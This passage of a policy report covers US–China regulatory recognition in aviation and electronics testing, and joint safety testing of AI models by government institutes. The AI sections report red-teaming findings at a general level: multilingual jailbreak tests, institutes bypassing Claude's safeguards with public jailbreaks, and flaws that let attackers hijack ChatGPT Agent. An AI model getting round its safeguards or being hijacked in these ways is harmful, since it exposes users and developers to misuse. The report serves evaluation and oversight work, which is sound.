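Ryan gives three reasons for this: the links between China's civil and military aerospace industries, government subsidies, and doubts about China's openness on safety. Most of the investigation concerns the first. The committee found that Western companies had lawfully passed advanced technology and expertise to Chinese firms, and that Honeywell, GE Aerospace and Collins had repeatedly obtained licences for transfers involving military end-users and other military-linked entities. The three companies told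 Reuters that they had complied with American export law.

These are stronger reasons to control exports than to refuse a certificate. During validation, design data flows mostly from the Chinese manufacturer to the FAA, so the United States would reveal relatively little. An American certificate could still help Comac sell more aircraft, and the profits might indirectly support military work, which is presumably the committee's concern. Subsidies raise a real question of fair competition, but they do not make an aircraft less safe.

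The committee's third reason, China's failure to publish its findings on the 2022 China Eastern crash, is directly relevant to recognition. The aircraft was American-made, and withholding the findings does not show that the CAAC would approve an unsafe Chinese design. But the FAA would depend on the CAAC to report faults in the C919, and an authority that withholds an embarrassing accident report might also be slow to report a defect. This evidence would have better supported a narrower recommendation, that the FAA certify no Chinese airliner until China publishes the report.

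The committee also warned that unilateral American restrictions on technology trade would hurt American companies without keeping many Western technologies from China, because firms in allied countries would take over the business. The same is true of certification. If EASA approved the C919 and the FAA refused to consider it, airlines in countries that accept either approval could still buy it. The FAA's refusal would mostly keep the jet out of the American market, where it has no known customer.

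This may be why the committee also put pressure on Europe. China Money Network's *House China Committee Urges U.S. to Block Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (2026) describes a letter to Airbus about its Chinese partnerships, and a proposed presumption against French purchases of American aerospace companies until the buyers cut their ties with China's military-linked industry. In June, *COMAC* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, had already gone further. It proposed that the United States lead an allied pact against buying Chinese airliners and work with countries such as Britain to deny Comac foreign engines.

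China's embassy in Washington said that China opposed moves to "overstretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and tech issues". *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Wang Ya'nan, the editor of a Beijing aerospace magazine. Wang called the proposals discriminatory and contrary to American law, and said that China could respond with its own measures. His legal point has some force, because the American statute on type certificates requires the FAA to issue a certificate when it finds that a design meets its standards. The statute makes no exception for a manufacturer's nationality, so a blanket refusal might need a new law.

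The FAA has not adopted the recommendation, and a House committee cannot impose it. Taken literally, the wording would cover Airbus as well as Comac, because Airbus assembles European-designed aircraft in China.

### What is left of the arrangement

The 2005 agreement and the 2017 procedures were probably still in force in December 2026, since neither government appears to have given notice to end them. The FAA's checklist for Chinese type certificates, updated in January 2025, cites the procedures paragraph by paragraph. This is good evidence that they were working then, though the update predates the worst of the 2025 trade dispute.

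China's acceptance of American products also survived. Beijing twice let Boeing deliveries resume after stopping them, and it never said it had stopped recognising the FAA's approvals. Continued recognition was in China's interest because its airlines fly large fleets of American aircraft that need parts and repairs, and rejecting American approvals would have hurt those airlines long after any trade dispute ended.

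It is harder to judge how much technical contact survived between the FAA and the CAAC. Their staff worked together on the 737 MAX review in 2019, and American investigators helped the CAAC with the China Eastern recorders in 2022, but there is no public sign of joint work on the C919. European and Chinese engineers worked together on that aircraft for much of 2026. The CAAC can therefore still do such work despite the political hostility between Washington and Beijing, but that hostility may have removed the occasion to do it with the FAA.

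For now, Chinese airliners have lost any realistic prospect of reaching the American market through the agreement. Manufacturers on both sides also lost the assurance that they could deliver approved products on time.

An AI agreement might last for similar reasons, since a government loses little by leaving an unused agreement in place. But it would not protect either country's companies from other measures. Chu notes that the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week as the committee's report. A Chinese developer would also gain less from American recognition than Comac does, because anyone can already download many Chinese models without a certificate. The motive for an agreement would probably have to come from each government's need to know what the other country's models can do. That need would remain even if they banned each other's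 models, whereas an aircraft certificate is of little use to a manufacturer that cannot sell the aircraft.

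## American withdrawal of recognition from Chinese electronics test laboratories

The aviation agreement remains in force, but the United States is ending its reliance on Chinese electronics testing, which it uses far more. Laboratories in China test most new wireless devices sold in America. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and telecommunications, barred laboratories with ties to the Chinese state from this work. In October 2026 it voted to bar every laboratory in China from December 2028.

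### How the FCC approves a device

Nearly every electronic device gives off radio energy, which can interfere with other equipment, so the FCC requires authorisation before a device is sold. Its rules also limit users' exposure to radio energy and require phones to work with hearing aids. Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise certain equipment that federal agencies or Congress consider a threat to national security.

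Suppliers of simpler devices may declare the devices compliant themselves. Phones, routers and most other devices with a radio transmitter need certification, which the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) divides between two organisations. A test laboratory measures the device's emissions and writes a report. A telecommunications certification body reviews the report and decides whether the device passes. It also sends the file to the FCC and later retests a sample of the products it has approved.

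In May 2025 the FCC recognised 39 certification bodies, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven countries that had mutual recognition agreements with the United States. None was in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore test a device, but a body outside China always decided whether to certify it.

### Who vouches for a laboratory

The FCC leaves most of the checking of laboratories to accreditation bodies, whose assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The FCC's rules deem an accredited laboratory competent to test the types of equipment its accreditation covers. An accreditation body must reassess the laboratory at least every two years.

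Accreditation bodies also need checking. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up a worldwide arrangement in which these bodies evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. China's national accreditation body joined, so in principle a report from a laboratory accredited in Beijing deserves the same confidence as one from a laboratory accredited in Maryland.

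But the arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments. The FCC counts a peer evaluation of this kind as evidence of an accreditation body's competence, yet by spring 2026 it had never recognised one from a country without a mutual recognition agreement. China has no such agreement, so its laboratories had to get accreditation from one of three American bodies. Those bodies had therefore already vouched for the technical competence of the laboratories that the FCC later stopped recognising.

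Chinese laboratories have not always had this route. In an April 2026 release, the FCC blames the Obama administration for abandoning in 2015 a requirement that a laboratory's home country give American laboratories reciprocal treatment.

### The ownership rule of May 2025

The FCC's order, adopted on 22 May 2025, bars recognition of any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include the governments that the Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries, among them China, Russia and Iran. They also include companies on several federal lists, such as the list of military end-users that worried Comac's suppliers. An entity counts as an owner if it holds at least 10% of a laboratory's shares or votes, and laboratories must report any holding of 5% or more. The rule applies wherever the laboratory is located, so a laboratory in Germany with a 10%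 Chinese state shareholder would also lose its recognition.

At the time, laboratories in China tested about 75% of all certified devices, according to the FCC. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that the new paperwork would take each of 706 recognised organisations about ten hours and cost at most $800,000 a year in total. That figure excludes the cost of moving tests to other laboratories.

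The rule took effect on 8 September 2025, and the same day the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The recognition of four others had already expired. According to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025), the companies could respond, and those with recognition kept it until the FCC formally ended it.

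In February 2026 the FCC withdrew recognition from six laboratories. One of them, named in an FCC *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry. By the end of April the total had reached 23, counting refusals and expiries, according to the second order in the series, the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). (The order's own list has only 22 different names, because one appears twice, and another passage puts the number at 21.)

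Several of the 23 laboratories were joint ventures with Western testing companies, including UL of the United States and TÜV Rheinland of Germany. They still lost recognition, because the rule depends on the prohibited entity's stake, regardless of who the other owners are.

### From ownership to location

The second order, adopted on 30 April 2026, favours laboratories in the United States and in countries that have promised American laboratories equal treatment. Devices with new technologies need guidance from FCC staff before certification. This can take several months, but devices tested in a favoured laboratory now go into a faster queue. Laboratories must also disclose how many people they employ on FCC work, and where.

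The order came with a proposal to stop recognising any laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement, regardless of who owns it. The commissioners adopted the ban unanimously on 29 October, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). A private Chinese laboratory with no state shareholder could satisfy the 2025 rule, but under the ban it will lose its recognition in 2028.

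This is a far larger change. According to the FCC's order of April 2026, American laboratories tested 3.6% of devices in 2024, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%. Neenan cites agency data showing that laboratories in China tested more than 82% of newly approved devices in 2025. If so, laboratories elsewhere will have to test more than five times as many devices as they did that year, which probably explains the two-year delay. The first withdrawals do not seem to have moved much testing out of China, although the ownership rule was in force for less than four months of 2025.

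### Security reasons and false results

The FCC's case rests mainly on the harm a laboratory could do. Test laboratories receive new products before the public does, along with confidential documents about them. The Justice Department advised the FCC that foreign adversaries inside the programme could take intellectual property and business intelligence from American companies on a broad scale. FCC chairman Brendan Carr also said in October that the laboratories could let insecure equipment into the American market, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

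There is little evidence that any of this happened. The April 2026 order describes how quickly Huawei and two other Chinese companies copied features of Apple's iPhone X, but it does not connect the copying to a test laboratory. By April 2018, when Apple's executives noticed the resemblance, anyone could have bought the phone and taken it apart. Still, thefts of this kind are hard to prove, and a regulator need not wait for proof before limiting access to secrets.

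A more practical reason is enforcement. The FCC can compel an American laboratory to answer its questions, and it considers laboratories in reciprocal countries bound by the agreements. It says companies elsewhere have used the international rules on serving legal papers to avoid answering for repeated violations. It also cites the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which argues that some countries' security laws may force companies to cooperate with state intelligence. This argument applies to private laboratories as well as state-owned ones, which makes the ban on all laboratories in China a fairly natural extension of the ownership rule.

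In its summary of the 23 cases, the FCC cites ownership, control or direction by a foreign adversary. None of its reasons depends on a laboratory having reported a wrong measurement, and it does not appear to have accused any of these laboratories of falsifying results.

The FCC did find false results at another laboratory. In June 2026 its *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) named SLG-CPC, a company in Dongguan. FCC staff had found that 33 product approvals relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted copying data from one report to another and blamed poor internal review. The FCC began proceedings to withdraw the laboratory's recognition and counted the case separately from the 23.

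SLG-CPC is a serious case because nobody knows what proper tests of those products would have found. It also exposes a weakness in accreditation, since assessors had judged the laboratory competent, and it may well have been, but a competent laboratory can still skip tests. Certification bodies then accepted the copied reports. One case cannot show how common such fraud is, in China or elsewhere, and it is not evidence against the 23 laboratories that lost recognition for a different reason.

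The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew accreditation from Chinese laboratories in January 2026. In a statement that the FCC quotes, it expressed a broader distrust, arguing that it could not rely on "self-attestations or paper compliance alone" in countries without the rule of law.

### Objections from industry and from China

Electronics companies mostly accepted the FCC's aim but disputed its method. According to the FCC's summary of the comments, several organisations wanted closer oversight of individual laboratories instead of bans on whole countries. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, recommended focusing on the point of testing and on checks of products already on sale. The Information Technology Industry Council was concerned about the proposals' scope. An American trade group for testing laboratories later asked the FCC to word the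 wider ban narrowly, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*.

Nobody opposed the faster queue for American and allied laboratories. Some supporters were testing companies that could expect to gain business from it, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little.

The Chinese government raised legal and commercial objections. Its market regulator told the FCC that the measures broke the non-discrimination rules in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The FCC replied that those rules do not cover the conditions for accrediting laboratories. It quoted a 1979 version of the agreement, since replaced, but its conclusion is probably right. The current text only encourages members to admit foreign laboratories on equal terms, and a separate exception protects essential security interests.

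After the October vote, China's commerce ministry warned that the ban would raise testing costs and delay new products, which would also hurt American companies and consumers. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the ministry also said that China had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the American side had "responded negatively". The ministry threatened further measures. Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026) reports that it had already taken some in response to earlier restrictions.

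If the ministry's account is accurate, it weakens the American argument about reciprocity, because the FCC is penalizing Chinese laboratories for the lack of an agreement that Washington declined to discuss. But an agreement would have resolved only part of the American complaint. The ownership rule applies whether or not a country has an agreement, so the state-owned laboratories would still have lost recognition.

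### A laboratory's position and a regulator's

The aviation agreement works between regulators, whereas in electronics the United States recognised individual laboratories and the Chinese government had no formal role.

| | The CAAC, for Chinese aircraft | A laboratory in China, for electronics |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States accepts | Findings that a design meets American rules | Measurements of a device |
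| Who judged its competence | The FAA | An American accreditation body |
| Control by the Chinese state | Expected | Disqualifying since 2025 |
| Whose secrets it sees | The Chinese manufacturer's | Those of any client, including American companies |
| How recognition ends | Either side gives 60 days' notice | The FCC issues an order or changes its rules |

American regulators thus treat control by the Chinese state in opposite ways. The FAA wants its counterpart to be a government authority that answers for its findings and keeps monitoring the design. The FCC objects to state control of a laboratory because Beijing could give the laboratory instructions. Both positions are reasonable, because the CAAC sends the FAA information about Chinese products, whereas the laboratories received confidential information about American ones.

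Recognising laboratories one at a time was quick and required no diplomacy, and it let American companies test their products close to the factories that made them. But the FCC could also remove the laboratories without consulting Beijing or losing Chinese recognition of American laboratories, since China had granted none. When the FCC found the copied reports in Dongguan, no Chinese partner had a duty to investigate or to check whether other laboratories were doing the same.

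A Chinese AI evaluator would, for now, be in the same position as the electronics laboratories, because no agreement gives it the standing that the aviation agreement gives the CAAC. The main candidates are state institutes or work closely with the government. CAICT, whose electronics laboratory lost its recognition in February 2026, also tests AI models. Most of these bodies would fail an ownership rule like the FCC's, however good their tests were. International accreditation would not help them much, because it covers competence, and the FCC objected to who might control the laboratories.

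Evaluating AI models would be closer to the CAAC's work than to an electronics laboratory's. A second laboratory can measure a phone's emissions again fairly cheaply, but a finding about a model's dangers rests largely on the evaluators' judgement, so an American agency would need to know the evaluators well before accepting their findings.

Whether the FCC's security argument applied would depend on whose models the evaluator tested. A Chinese institute with early access to an unreleased American model would see secrets far more valuable than a phone's design, and the US government would almost certainly refuse such access. If the institute tested only Chinese models and reported its findings to the United States, it would see no American secrets, and the remaining danger would be a false or careless report. A laboratory's ownership is a poor guide to whether its reports are reliable, and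 the FCC caught the laboratory in Dongguan by comparing its reports.

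## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tested models jointly since late 2024. A network of ten members has run exercises mainly to learn how to test. The American and British institutes have also examined unreleased models to assess how dangerous they were. China has not taken part, though in September 2026 it began a new round of official talks with the United States on AI risks.

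### The network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The British and American governments had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

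China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, but it had no single safety institute when the network formed a year later. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to represent the country in such work, but the association has not joined the network.

### Three exercises on how to test

The members ran three joint exercises in the network's first nine months.

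| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several, some with public weights and some closed |
| Subject | Academic knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | Refusal of harmful requests in ten languages | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain |
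| Listed participants | The three leaders | Nine members | Nine members |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot as a "proof-of-concept" before the San Francisco meeting, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they needed no special access. Most of the topics they tested were harmless. Questions on academic knowledge have agreed answers, which makes it easier to see whether two institutes are measuring the same thing.

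The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the three leaders and six other participants. The nine participants tested two models with public weights in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

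The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The participants also had trouble measuring this. Some literal translations lacked local context. A request about an American social security number, for instance, means little to a user in Nairobi, so a refusal in Kiswahili might show only that the model was confused. The participants had other AI models grade the answers and people check them, and the two did not always agree. They concluded that both needed clearer instructions. A reply that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful details anyway can pass or fail depending on the grader's instructions.

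The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants took their tasks from public collections and studied the testing method more than the models' scores.

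Agents are harder to test consistently because a small difference early on can change all the steps that follow. They can also look safe by accident. If a faulty setup stops an agent from opening a customer database, the agent cannot leak the data, and a careless grader would record a pass. Evaluators have to read the agent's step-by-step record to notice the fault, which takes far longer than reading a single answer.

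The United States co-led the pilot but appears not to have taken part in the two later, larger exercises, even though the partners were all friendly. It is missing from the list of participants in both. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names nine members for the third exercise, while Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, perhaps because the network has ten members. The United States remained in the network, and CAISI hosted a meeting on methods in San Diego in December 2025.

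### American and British tests before release

The American and British institutes began working together under an April 2024 agreement, which included a plan for at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release. The British institute had its own arrangements with the companies.

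The two institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released that December. They divided the work, each running its own tests on the same model and sharing its findings with the other. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. For comparison, they gave the tests to older models.

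Their published figures on hacking show how far two competent institutes can differ on the same model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British: "apprentice" level challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

In the American tests, Claude was slightly behind the best older model and o1 was well ahead of it. The British tests reversed the order of Claude and o1. The results could differ without either institute having made a mistake, because the two sets of challenges tested somewhat different skills and a model may do better on public challenges if it saw the solutions during training. The British set had 47 challenges at several levels of difficulty, including 32 that the institute had written and kept private.

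Some of the differences are too small to matter. The gap between 32.5% and 35% in the American results is one challenge out of 40. The British comparison score's rise from 29% to 46% in about a month is harder to explain, because the new Claude model, the obvious addition to the comparison group, had scored only 36%. The British institute probably changed part of its method between the two reports.

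The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The evaluators rewrote some of their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. An institute that had run its usual setup without these changes would have reported that the model was less capable, making it appear safer.

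Both institutes got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, the American one with jailbreaks that were already public. This finding was easier to reproduce because one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

In 2025 the institutes divided the work further. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. For this work OpenAI supplied versions with some protections removed and let the testers see the reasoning of its internal safety monitor.

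### Why the same test gives different results

Even the same questions can produce very different scores. In 2023 engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three programs that gave Meta's LLaMA model the same well-known test of academic knowledge. Two of them scored it at about 64%, and the third at 49%. The test is multiple choice, and the first two programs looked at which letter the model preferred. The third compared how likely the model was to produce the full text of each answer. All three methods are defensible, but a government that saw only the scores might have thought they came from different models.

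The first kind of program can also mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes "The answer is B" and the program accepts only "B". Results also depend on other settings, such as how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work, and how much randomness the evaluator allows in its answers. In hacking tests, for example, a model will usually solve more challenges with ten attempts than with one.

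AI evaluation is a much less settled science than aviation testing, and the network has moved slowly towards agreement on methods. After the San Diego meeting, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work (NIST, 2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes both this consensus and the remaining disagreements. The members did not agree on a fuller document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), until July 2026, 20 months after the pilot. It covers automated tests of language models, which are easier to standardise than tests with human participants.

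Joint testing is meant largely to find disagreements, so not every disagreement is a failure of the testing. If the American institute alone had tested o1, readers would have concluded that the model was clearly the best at hacking at the time.

### What testers need, and what changes between rivals

If a model's weights are public, each institute can download them and run the model on its own computers. The two institutes can confirm that they have the same file by comparing short digital fingerprints of their copies. This works equally well between rivals, so the United States and China could get the access that the network needed for its first two exercises.

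Closed models are harder to test because the evaluator normally sends questions to the developer's servers. The developer could in principle read the questions, or answer them with a different model from the one it sells. The British institute could accept this risk with OpenAI because the company had agreed to cooperate and both governments wanted the tests to succeed. A Chinese institute sending its best hacking tests to servers in California would have to assume that American officials might see them, and an American institute would have the same worry about servers in Hangzhou.

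Secure facilities matter most for dangerous tests. An agent that looks for software flaws, for example, must be tested on an isolated network so that it cannot attack real computers. Allies can build their own facilities and trust each other's descriptions of them. Rivals might need a site that both could inspect, though neither would want to run its most secret tests there.

Institutes also need legal permission to share sensitive findings. American law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The United States can share some of it with Britain under a 1958 defence agreement, but it has no such agreement with China, and its arms export rules generally forbid sending military technical data there. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to any foreign organisation except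 the maker of the product. If a joint test showed that a model could find such flaws, the Chinese evaluators might not be allowed to show their American partners the evidence.

The United States and China also have no obvious existing agreement to rely on for joint tests. When they renewed their science and technology agreement for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. A joint test using ordinary knowledge questions might not need a special legal basis, but one on weapons certainly would.

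### Official contact between Washington and Beijing

No joint test by American and Chinese government institutes is publicly known. But the two governments have discussed AI risks, and by November 2026 their talks had come close to the subject of testing.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. No similar meeting followed until a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two countries agreed to begin new talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials as saying that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for the United States to take part, though it probably also makes China careful about what it reveals.

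Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks in its AI talks with China, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Some headlines called them simply the "first" dialogue, although the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

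During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

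The incident channel is closer to continued airworthiness than to testing, because it concerns problems that appear after a model is in use. It could still help evaluators, because a government that receives a detailed enough warning about a serious incident can test whether the model does the same thing again.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This seems to be the clearest official American statement on testing with China. It describes an exchange of methods, which is well short of testing a model together, and gives only one side's expectation.

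There is little sign yet that the exchange happened. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions model testing. By early December no one had publicly reported that the November round of the dialogue took place, although officials could have held it quietly.

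In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Common standards would make joint testing easier, but Wang did not propose any tests.

Unofficial US–China contact on AI began earlier. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and national security, and describes shared concerns about AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks. Such meetings can prepare ideas for governments, but they do not involve testing models. American and Chinese academics also test models in some of their joint papers, but the results do not bind either government. Institutions in each country also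 test the other's models separately. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory included American models in a 2025 study of frontier risks.

### Is joint testing unrealistic?

The United States and China probably will not test models together. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust, competition and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to wider cooperation. The latest US chip restrictions came only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent, the official who promised an exchange on testing, also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump publicly rejected new guardrails at home while the September talks were under way, according to *The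 U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

The American record with friendly countries is also discouraging. The United States declined to join the network's second and third exercises, which used public prompts and covered mostly ordinary risks, so it would need a strong reason to do something similar with China. It did test unreleased models with Britain, but Britain is one of its closest intelligence partners, and even then the British institute kept most of its hacking challenges private.

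The network's exercises required much less than the American and British work on unreleased models, which is what sceptics usually have in mind. Nobody handed over a secret model or a secret test. An American and a Chinese institute could likewise test a Chinese model whose weights are public, each working in its own building, and then compare their scores and the records behind them. The main drawbacks would be a few weeks of staff time and some political criticism.

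Rival governments have carried out harder joint tests than those of AI models. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their own instruments to Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of such tests, and they ratified the treaty in 1990. The two governments trusted each other much less than the United States trusts Britain, but each wanted evidence about the other's methods.

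The comparison has a weakness, because a model's score depends on the evaluator's skill, while an explosion's size doesn't depend on who measures it. Either side could also deliberately use poor prompts to hide how well it can make a model perform. If the Chinese institute reported a score of 30% and the American institute 50%, the Chinese institute might be less skilled or might be concealing its skill. Testing models on harmless subjects would reduce this temptation, since neither government gains much by hiding its skill at getting answers to chemistry questions, but the results would be weaker evidence of how well the institutes test models on weapons.

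Joint testing of unreleased models, or joint testing that uses secret weapons tests, looks unrealistic between the two countries for now. A public exercise like the network's pilot looks more realistic because it is technically easy and would fit within the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. Persuading Washington to do with China what it has mostly stopped doing with the rest of the network would be harder.

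## Proposals to recognise AI certificates across borders

Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals for countries to rely on each other's oversight of AI. None appears to work out how the US–China aviation agreement could serve as a model. The most detailed one borrows from a different part of aviation, in which an international body audits governments. Under EU law, foreign organisations could certify some AI systems. The closest thing to a proposal for the United States and China is one line in a November 2026 report, which recommends starting with joint evaluations.

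### Certifying countries instead of companies

The idea goes back largely to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization. The organisation would set minimum standards for how countries regulate their AI industries, and certify countries that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Each government would oversee its own companies. The organisation would monitor companies directly only as a service to governments without a capable regulator.

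In one version, a government would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Before training a large model, a developer would tell its regulator which data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess what dangers the model might pose.

Participating countries would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips. For example, a carmaker that used a voice assistant trained in an uncertified country would lose access to every participating market.

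Trager and colleagues also suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to enforce them would risk its own certificate. Without this condition, each government would hope that another would punish a rule-breaker, because doing so usually harms the government that does it. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if one large market left, because the others would then have less reason to stay.

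### What the proposal takes from aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal combines features of three existing bodies, none of which can itself punish a country. ICAO audits each country's system for overseeing aviation and publishes the results. The FAA can then bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way, and ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that does badly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. It also uses 11 intended outcomes to check whether a country's laws work in practice.

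Trager and colleagues find the record of these bodies encouraging. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Compliance with the money-laundering rules rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The accident figures are weak evidence that ICAO's audits work, since aircraft and engines also improved greatly. The compliance figures are better evidence that outside pressure makes governments adopt rules, though they don't show how much money laundering the rules prevented.

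This recognition would be much broader than that between the FAA and the CAAC. Under the 2017 procedures, the FAA accepts Chinese findings about a particular design and can re-examine the parts it doubts. A certificate from the proposed organisation would cover a country's whole system of AI oversight, so an importing government might learn very little from it about any one model. Governments could add their own inspections of other countries, as the FAA does, but Trager and colleagues warn that this might make the international certificate less valuable.

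### Why rivals might stay out

The proposal protects company secrets fairly well, because no international inspector would examine the most advanced models, but the standards could still reveal some. For instance, the organisation would need to know how efficient the best training methods are in order to choose a sensible limit on computing power. A government could recommend a limit without explaining it, much as governments give intelligence to nuclear inspectors without revealing their sources, but other countries would have less reason to accept the limit.

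Politics is the larger difficulty. Trager and colleagues observe that the great powers' interests largely align in aviation and nuclear energy. In AI, however, a government might use monitoring to learn what a rival's companies can do.

China would also gain less than the proposal requires. Under the proposal, certification would be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient. Washington restricts these exports to China for military reasons, so China could pass every audit and still not get the chips. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download many Chinese models and build one into a product without saying so.

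The 2023 proposal also considers a smaller club of friendly countries, which would be quicker to set up and whose members would be more willing to share information. But countries outside the club would have less reason to respect its standards, and a club without China would not address the problem between Washington and Beijing.

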